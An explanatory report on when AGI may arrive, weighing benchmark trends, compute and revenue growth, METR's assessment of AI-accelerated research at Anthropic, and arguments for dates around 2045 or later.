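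Resolved benchmark forecasts also test beliefs only about the speed of progress, not about how much ability AGI requires. Scores can rise faster than general ability because developers optimise for well-known tests and the questions sometimes leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

The record therefore justifies correcting some forecasts, such as the LEAP experts' median date of 2030 for an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Reaching eight hours from the 1.5 hours that the panel saw as its starting point would take about 2.4 doublings in some four years, or one every 20 months. Recent doublings have taken about four months. Experts have repeatedly expected slowdowns like this that did not happen, so an earlier date is more likely than theirs.

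Todd's scorecard is a reason to widen the range of possible AGI dates and to take the early ones more seriously than LEAP's panel does. It does not provide a new median, or justify moving the panel's date earlier by the same number of years. The experts might have underestimated how fast AI would improve on software tests and still be right that much of office work depends on abilities that no test measures. They might also have placed AGI too early.

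Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree on what those scores mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates are far apart, disagree mainly about what the scores mean.

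Research on forecasting offers little help beyond a few years, because few researchers want to wait decades for results. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging exception, a study of forecasts that looked 25 years ahead, but expresses uncertainty about how far to trust it. AGI forecasts have no track record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check calibration, which is whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The arrival of AGI would be only one event, too few to measure calibration.

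Several forecasts that come due in the next few years cover adoption as well as ability. LEAP's experts expect driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while superforecasters expect 2%. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that the world at the end of 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI equals or surpasses the best people in most fields. They gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI can handle about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. In METR's tests, AI already completes half of the tasks at lengths well beyond eight hours, though freelance jobs are messier than test tasks.

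The 2022 tournament also included a question more directly about AGI, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, it will count heavily against the superforecasters. Both groups thought it very unlikely, though, so the absence of such a statement will reveal little about which group was better.

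## Why might the transition come well before 2045?

People who expect AGI within a few years argue that companies are increasing spending and computing power at a rate they can't sustain for long, that AI's measured abilities have grown faster since 2024, and that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The first two trends would fit a date in the 2030s about as well as one in 2027, so the case for the earliest dates depends mostly on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

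### Growth that cannot last

Much of the progress in AI has come from spending more on computing power. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the chip buyers that Epoch AI tracks increased their spending by a factor of about 2.7 each year. At that rate, they would be spending about $36 trillion a year by the end of 2030, nearly a third of what the world now produces annually.

Customers can finance part of the growth for a while. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. The rate rose because Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year, now makes up more of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep that pace once it earns most of the revenue. Even if revenue grew only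 3.2-fold a year from $100 billion in July 2026, it would pass $10 trillion in 2030, so either growth will slow sharply by about then or AI will already have transformed the economy.

If bigger budgets and larger systems bring AGI closer, its chance of arriving in a given year should be highest while budgets and systems are growing fastest. Consider two hypothetical forecasters. The first gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, provided it has not arrived already. The second gives it 10% a year through 2031, while budgets and systems grow quickly, and 2% a year after that.

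| | 4% every year | 10% a year to 2031, then 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | 18% | 41% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2045 | 54% | 55% |
| Median year | 2043 | 2040 |
| Chance by the end of 2045 if there is no AGI by the end of 2031 | 44% | 25% |
| New median year in that case | 2048 | 2066 |

The two forecasters almost agree about 2045 but disagree greatly about the next five years. If 2031 ended without AGI, the one who assumed a constant rate would move the median five years later, and the other would move it 26 years later.

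This reasoning supports a forecast in which the yearly chance peaks early, but growth in budgets doesn't show whether that peak is 10% or 1%. The size of the drop after 2031 is also debatable, because the data centres would still exist and researchers would still be improving their software.

### Faster scores since 2024

Epoch AI has found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The report attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new kind of training could produce a single increase in pace, and the public index is consistent with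 that so far because it has kept rising by 14 or 15 points a year. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep increasing.

### When AI improves AI

Progress feeds on itself only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it achieves with a given amount of computation, and let R be the speed of research. The growth rate of A is then

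g = R / A^β

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does the research, better software also makes research faster, so that R = cA^φ. Substituting this gives

g = cA^(φ − β)

When φ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. When they are equal, growth is steady, and when φ is smaller, growth slows. Roodman fitted the same hyperbolic equation to world output, with b in place of φ − β.

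Suppose each doubling of software quality takes twice as much work as the last. If the improved AI makes research 2.2 times as fast, the next doubling takes 9% less time than the last one. If it makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the next doubling takes a third longer.

Even if growth fades, progress would continue because companies also hire people and buy chips, but AI would have sped up research only for a time, without causing an explosion. We cannot tell from one year of faster progress whether growth will fade or explode, because in either case research speeds up at first when AI suddenly becomes useful to researchers.

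### The laboratories' own figures

Most measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research come from the companies that sell it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also estimates what share of its AI research Claude "leads", under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post by Benjamin Todd that extrapolates this data. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly do nearly all of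 it by the end of that year. However, automation could rise quickly and then stall if the remaining tasks are the ones that need the most judgement.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI next aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

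These figures show that AI does a growing share of the work, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. A company can produce eight times as much code and still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They studied test scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

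METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one (the old pace plus 80% of the increase). Applying the same 80% to METR's range gives 1.24 to 2.6 times.

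The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They rose as much in the last year as in the previous two. The estimate depends partly on internal models that outsiders cannot test, and including the latest of these raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

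METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of its reasons for the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

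McCandlish's reason is plausible, but outsiders still cannot check the most important step, which is attributing the faster progress to AI. Anthropic's interests could also have biased its account in either direction. It was about to sell shares to the public and had reason to impress investors, but its safety policy also had a threshold for exactly this kind of acceleration.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as shortages of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms, and found no significant bottleneck. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. METR was told that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, though there were signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

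### Had the pace already doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

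In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was a factor just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

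In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

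These statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling before it observes one. METR's report only partly answers the earlier finding of no doubling. It shows that the public wording in August made the acceleration look smaller than the private figures did, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

### Reasons for doubt

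Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports this objection along with a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Shlegeris is right about METR's reasoning, but his reply does not show whether Ord's lower figure is correct.

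According to Bot Mutiny, METR's own estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was. Its models might also be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but wrote that he came away convinced.

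The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which neither a program nor a language model can grade, might not have sped up as much. Faster progress on benchmarks therefore does not refute Ramez Naam's finding that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. But benchmarks can also miss progress. Scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, although AI has begun producing results on open problems.

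Reports from Anthropic's staff offer some evidence about real work. In interviews and informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report because of the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

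### What a doubling requires

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, checked whether a figure like 12 makes sense. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each contributed half of the old pace and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast as before for the total to double, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1.

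Making software improve three times as fast takes more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model, known to economists as Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. The same steps give the labour needed for other speed-ups:

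| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra starts from a wider range for software, two to three times, which gives four to nine times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and further progress takes more work. She compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each researcher having nine assistants.

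Her estimate is close to what the staff report, and would remain so even if they were wrong by a fairly large margin. If they overestimate their productivity twofold and the true figure is 6, overall progress in the model is still 1.7 times as fast. The result depends more on labour's share of research output. If that share is only a third and experiments account for the rest, doubling overall progress would take 27 times the labour, which is more than anyone at Anthropic claims. Something besides AI's help with labour would then have to contribute to the doubling.

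Cotra's calculation also explains why doubling the pace of progress is easier than keeping it doubled. The human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice its old speed. Evidence that the loop had become explosive would be a pace that kept rising while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before. Several years at twice the old speed would not be enough to show this. METR has reported signs that some growth rates recently increased further, but Anthropic redacted much of the information outsiders would need to judge those signs.

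### From a faster pace to an earlier date

LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI if it comes this century, and they answered half a year before METR's report. Suppose they had the old pace of progress in mind, so that at the end of 2026 the world still needed 24 years of progress at that pace. The date then depends on what happens to the pace from 2027:

| Pace compared with the old one | Date |
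|---|---|
| Unchanged | End of 2050 |
| Twice as fast in 2027, then back to the old pace | End of 2049 |
| 1.3 times as fast | Mid-2045 |
| 1.4 times as fast | Early 2044 |
| Twice as fast | End of 2038 |
| 3 times as fast | End of 2034 |
| Twice as fast in 2027, and doubling every year after that | 2030 |

At the low end of METR's range, a forecast of 2050 becomes 2045. A lasting doubling of the pace of progress brings it to 2038, and a date before about 2034 requires the acceleration to continue. The table is probably too favourable to early dates in applying one company's measurement to the whole field and in treating progress on well-specified tasks as progress towards AGI. Some of the experts may also have already allowed for acceleration, in which case the table counts it twice.

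Several researchers who know the subject well have moved to dates near the bottom of the table. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, he now says he was seriously wrong and considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely after METR's report. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within the next year. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports in its headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Shlegeris's estimate is compatible with that headline, but it also means he thinks superintelligence will probably take longer.

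Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had long argued that the transition would probably be gradual, now considers a very fast one possible within a year. He revised his forecast in November 2026, in three days of talks and an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz summarises his new view as very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months. This can't be compared directly with other forecasters' median years, because "potential" doesn't specify a probability and a takeover is a different event from AGI. Christiano also called for a pause until researchers have made much more progress on alignment and security.

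Most of these revisions respond to the same METR report, so they are not separate confirmations of its finding. Mowshowitz, who had expected roughly what METR found, changed his dates little. He cautions that past measurements are noisy and that a small difference in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date greatly. That problem remains with METR's report, because it covers one year and gives three quite different speeds as plausible.

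### A deliberate slowdown

Most of these early dates assume that companies continue at full speed. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. People who hold this view see a decision to slow down as the main way an early date could turn out wrong.

Such a decision is possible. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed. Anthropic itself had not visibly slowed by October, when METR still estimated that it was progressing at twice the old pace. Crossing the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is not a decision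 to stop either. According to 80,000 Hours, the measures attached to it are better protection against theft of the models and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

How much a slowdown delays AGI depends on how long it lasts and who joins it. Suppose AGI needs two more years of work at full speed and would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028. A one-year pause by every leading company would move it to the end of 2029, or somewhat earlier if new chips and ideas published during the pause made later work faster. Working at half speed throughout would move it to the end of 2030. To delay it until the end of 2045, the companies would have to stop for 17 years or work at about a tenth of full speed for 19. Governments would probably have to enforce a slowdown that long, because any company that left it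 could be two years from AGI.

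## Why might it come around 2045 or later?

People arrive at dates around 2045 in two ways. Some think AI still lacks many of the abilities that human work requires, so AGI itself is decades away. Others think capable systems could come much sooner, but firms and governments will need decades to put them to use. The results of 2026 are mainly evidence against the first view. They are weaker evidence about the second, because one year is too short to show how long an economy takes to reorganise.

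### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, who left Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has made the most detailed case for 2045. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He told Patel on the podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* that he expected an AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does "around 2045", about a decade earlier than the episode's title implies. Erdil's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu puts the date about five years earlier than Erdil does.

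Erdil starts from revenue because no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and he estimates the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. He reasons that when customers pay that much for AI, AI is probably doing those jobs. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

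Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. The revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. For AI, he finds it plausible that the growth rate will fall by about 30% with each doubling.

So far, growth in AI revenue has sped up instead, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. The table applies Erdil's rule to these newer figures. It starts from the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 and shows when revenue would reach $20 trillion.

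| Growth at the start | If growth never slows | If the growth rate falls 30% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold a year | Early 2029 | Late 2037 |
| 4.7-fold a year | End of 2029 | 2041 |
| 3.2-fold a year | Early 2031 | 2046 |
| 2-fold a year | Early 2034 | 2060 |

A date in the 2040s is therefore still possible after two years of very fast growth, if the slowdown starts soon. The threshold is the weaker part of the calculation. It assumes that AI will earn as much as the people it replaces, but competition between AI companies could push prices far below wages. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, revenue would only have to reach $2 trillion, and the date in the table would move from 2046 to 2031.

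### Enough computers to replace everyone

Erdil reaches a similar date by estimating the growth of computing hardware. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. At 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each brain, humanity's total is a little under 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ calculations per second, or one two-thousandth of the human total. If chips keep improving at the usual rate and the world eventually spends $10 trillion a year on them, capacity would be about ten times the human total after 20 years.

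Computing capacity has recently grown faster than this requires. If sales of computing power kept doubling every six months or so, as they did until 2025, total capacity would match that of all human brains combined around the middle of 2030. But by then buyers would be spending more than $20 trillion a year on chips. The date depends on when spending levels off and on whether AI needs as much computation as a brain.

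Erdil's reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks evolution has made easy for people are the hardest for machines. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. He expects an even smaller advantage on the remaining work. In 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, close to world output per person, and he saw no reason for that figure to rise soon. Revenue growth in 2026 probably raised it, unless computing capacity also grew eightfold.

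Some critics object that he leaves out AI that is faster and cleverer than any human. They imagine a civilisation in which everybody's brain runs 50 times slower and the smartest person is only as clever as today's average. That civilisation would invent things much more slowly than ours, so they argue that AI faster and cleverer than us by the same margin should speed invention up.

### The price of each advance

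Besiroglu estimates the remaining work differently. He counts about three large advances in the past ten years, first in complex games, then in language, then in abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. Over the same period, developers increased training computation by nine or ten orders of magnitude, so each advance took about three years and a thousandfold increase in computation.

Besiroglu lists several abilities that AI may still be missing, including staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do. If each required as much additional computing power as earlier abilities did, those three would take another nine tenfold increases. He thinks the world can afford only three or four more before data centres, power plants and chip factories take up a sizeable share of its output.

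The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the latest abilities had required little extra computation. Developers used about 1% more to turn a text predictor into a competent chatbot, and reasoning also took only a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu answered that these steps look easy only because of everything built before them, and that nobody could have trained a reasoning model in 2015.

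Later evidence supports Patel on at least one of the three abilities. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the METR tasks that take people 16 hours. Less than a year had passed, far too little time for computation to grow another thousandfold. However, the tasks were mostly in software, and AI can only complete much shorter tasks in real research. Besiroglu's count is also arbitrary, since dividing the same decade into ten smaller advances would mean that each required much less computation.

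### Research as a bottleneck

Erdil also doubted that automating AI research alone could cause an explosion of progress, since researchers need experiments and data as well as ideas. He therefore expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, contradicts that expectation, since AI still assisted with only a small share of working hours.

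The bottlenecks he described may still matter. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. A twofold speed-up at one company that was also buying more chips falls far short of that.

It is unclear whether Erdil's median is still 2045. FutureSearch included him in its comparison of forecasters but did not say whether he was among those who shortened their timelines in early 2026. By his reasoning, the revenue figures and METR's report both support an earlier median than the one he gave in 2025.

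### Is something essential missing?

A stronger claim is that more computation and training will never be enough, because current methods lack an essential ingredient. The best-known supporters of this claim disagree about which ingredient is missing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI must learn how the physical world works from more than text. Gary Marcus wants neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules, so that they reason reliably in unfamiliar situations. Andrej Karpathy has stressed that models do not keep learning from experience as an employee does.

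Even if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, it need not take until 2045. LeCun and Karpathy both put human-level AI about a decade away, in the mid-2030s. A missing idea makes the date harder to predict, since somebody could have it next year or in 2060.

Some evidence suggests that AI's abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides human cognition into ten areas and adapts psychological tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. If the score kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% before 2030, but GPT-5 still had severe weaknesses in basic areas such as long-term memory. The average can keep rising while one area stays near zero, and weakness in that area could be enough to keep AI out of many jobs.

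One of the two practical tests Erdil and Besiroglu described was booking a flight, which Erdil expected AI to manage by the end of 2025. He did not think success would show much, because even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. Scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, roughly tripled that year, so progress was about as fast as he expected.

The second test is to download a new video game that has no online guide and play it to the end. Besiroglu said that success would change his mind substantially, since the task combines vision, planning and a long series of actions. The lack of a guide matters because Claude had failed even in an old game that it knew well. Erdil pointed out that Claude had spent 48 hours stuck in a cave in *Pokémon Red*, though it could probably tell a player how to get out.

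Lists of what AI cannot do have become outdated. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers planned for every contingency. Systems that learn from data soon removed that limit. This is a good reason not to treat today's weaknesses as permanent, but it does not show how long any particular weakness will last.

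Tests of ordinary work suggest steady improvement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers judged AI's performance on thousands of tasks from their own fields. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. Near-perfect reliability, or better work, would take several more years.

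That would put even a gradual rise in the 2030s, but only for separate tasks. AI still failed at more than 95% of complete freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (April 2026). A project contains many tasks that have to fit together, so AI can succeed at most of the tasks and still fail at most projects. With 20 independent steps and 90% success on each, AI would finish only 12% of projects without an error.

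### A chain of ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most pessimistic well-known estimate in 2023, for an essay competition. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they list ten steps that must all succeed by 2043 and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
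| AI can learn new work faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 to match an hour of human work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
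| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

None of the ten figures looks absurd, but with so many of them, moderate changes have a large combined effect:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the cost step from 16% to 50% | 1.2% |
| Raise learning, cost and production to 80% each | 7% |
| Raise all five technical steps to 80% | 12% |
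| Raise all ten steps to 90% | 35% |

Critics call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People who divide an event into many steps tend to give each one a moderate probability, so the product is tiny almost regardless of the subject. They also overlook routes that skip a step. One critic compared the estimate to adding up five random quantities. The chance that all five are above average is about 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%, because high values can offset low ones. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

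In their reply to another reader, the two forecasters agreed that the steps are strongly correlated but said their figures already allowed for this. They gave chip production 46% only because they assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have put it much lower. This answers the charge that they multiplied the wrong numbers, but they still may not have raised the later figures enough. That is hard to judge because each later figure depends on imagining a world where several unlikely things have already happened.

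They conceded more about the list of events, which has five that could delay AI and none that could speed it up. A commenter suggested three that could: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes the remaining breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pays for everything else. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for AGI raises the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. They replied that this was "very reasonable".

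Later results have partly settled the dispute about learning. The critic argued that developers can train thousands of copies of an AI at once, so it need not take as long as a person to learn a job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that this works for board games, which a computer can simulate and score, but not for driving, where cars have to cover real roads and people have to check the results. Since then, trial-and-error training has brought rapid gains in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. These gains support the critic's point for such subjects, but it is still unclear how fast AI can learn physical work or anything else that is slow to judge.

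"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at a competitive price by 2043. That is much harder than achieving AGI, though the figure is often taken as a forecast about AGI. An expensive superhuman AGI would not count, nor would a cheap one with serious gaps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive quite some time before the transformation, so a reader could accept their figure and still expect AGI around 2030.

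### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the world will absorb AI over decades, as it absorbed electricity and the internet. In a presentation of their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces a method, such as large language models. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of it.

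New models directly speed up only the first stage. Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product made from it is useful. Electric power is the standard example of how long the later stages can take. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

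ChatGPT gained users within weeks, but the AI-assisted share of American working hours rose only from about 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in 2025. If that share follows an S-shaped curve and keeps its present pace, it would reach half of all hours in about 2033 and 90% in about 2040. The starting figure is very uncertain, so these dates could easily be off by several years. The projection also covers hours in which a person uses AI, and a firm would have to change far more to have AI work without the person.

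In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a gradual start does not make AI normal, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still change human life more than any before it. But the blogger thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

Another, more practical objection is that capable AI could speed up its own adoption by writing the software, training the staff and managing the changeover. None of the technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases could do this; electric motors, for example, could not redesign a factory. Laws, long contracts, safety approvals and construction would still slow adoption, so AI could shorten the delay without removing it. Hospitals and power grids would probably change later than software companies.

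The 2026 evidence therefore affects their argument less than Erdil's. METR measured how fast one company improves its models, which belongs to the first of Narayanan's stages. AI companies' revenue is a better sign of fast adoption, and later the share of work that firms give to AI without supervision will be too.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil's median forecast for American economic growth above 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, ten to 15 years after his median for the automation of remote work. Both are long timelines, but only the automation of remote work measures what AI can do.

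### What interest rates imply

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that investors do not expect a transformation soon. People save less if they expect to be much richer, because extra money will matter less to them then. They also save less if they expect to die. Either belief makes lenders demand a higher interest rate after inflation. Low long-term real rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither.

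A simplified calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a bond makes a single payment after T years, where T is ten or 30, and the payment is worth almost nothing to its owner if AI has by then made everyone extremely rich or killed them. If investors think the probability of either outcome is p, they will pay only 1 − p times the normal price, which adds about −ln(1 − p)/T to the yearly interest rate.

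| Chance of transformation before the bond pays | Added to a ten-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |

In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 76% chance of AGI by January 2037. If investors had agreed with him and expected AGI to transform the world at once, ten-year interest rates would have been about 14 percentage points higher than normal, and they were far below that. But if investors gave a transformation a 10% chance within 30 years, that would add less than half a percentage point to rates, which nobody could tell apart from the effects of government borrowing or of companies raising money for data centres.

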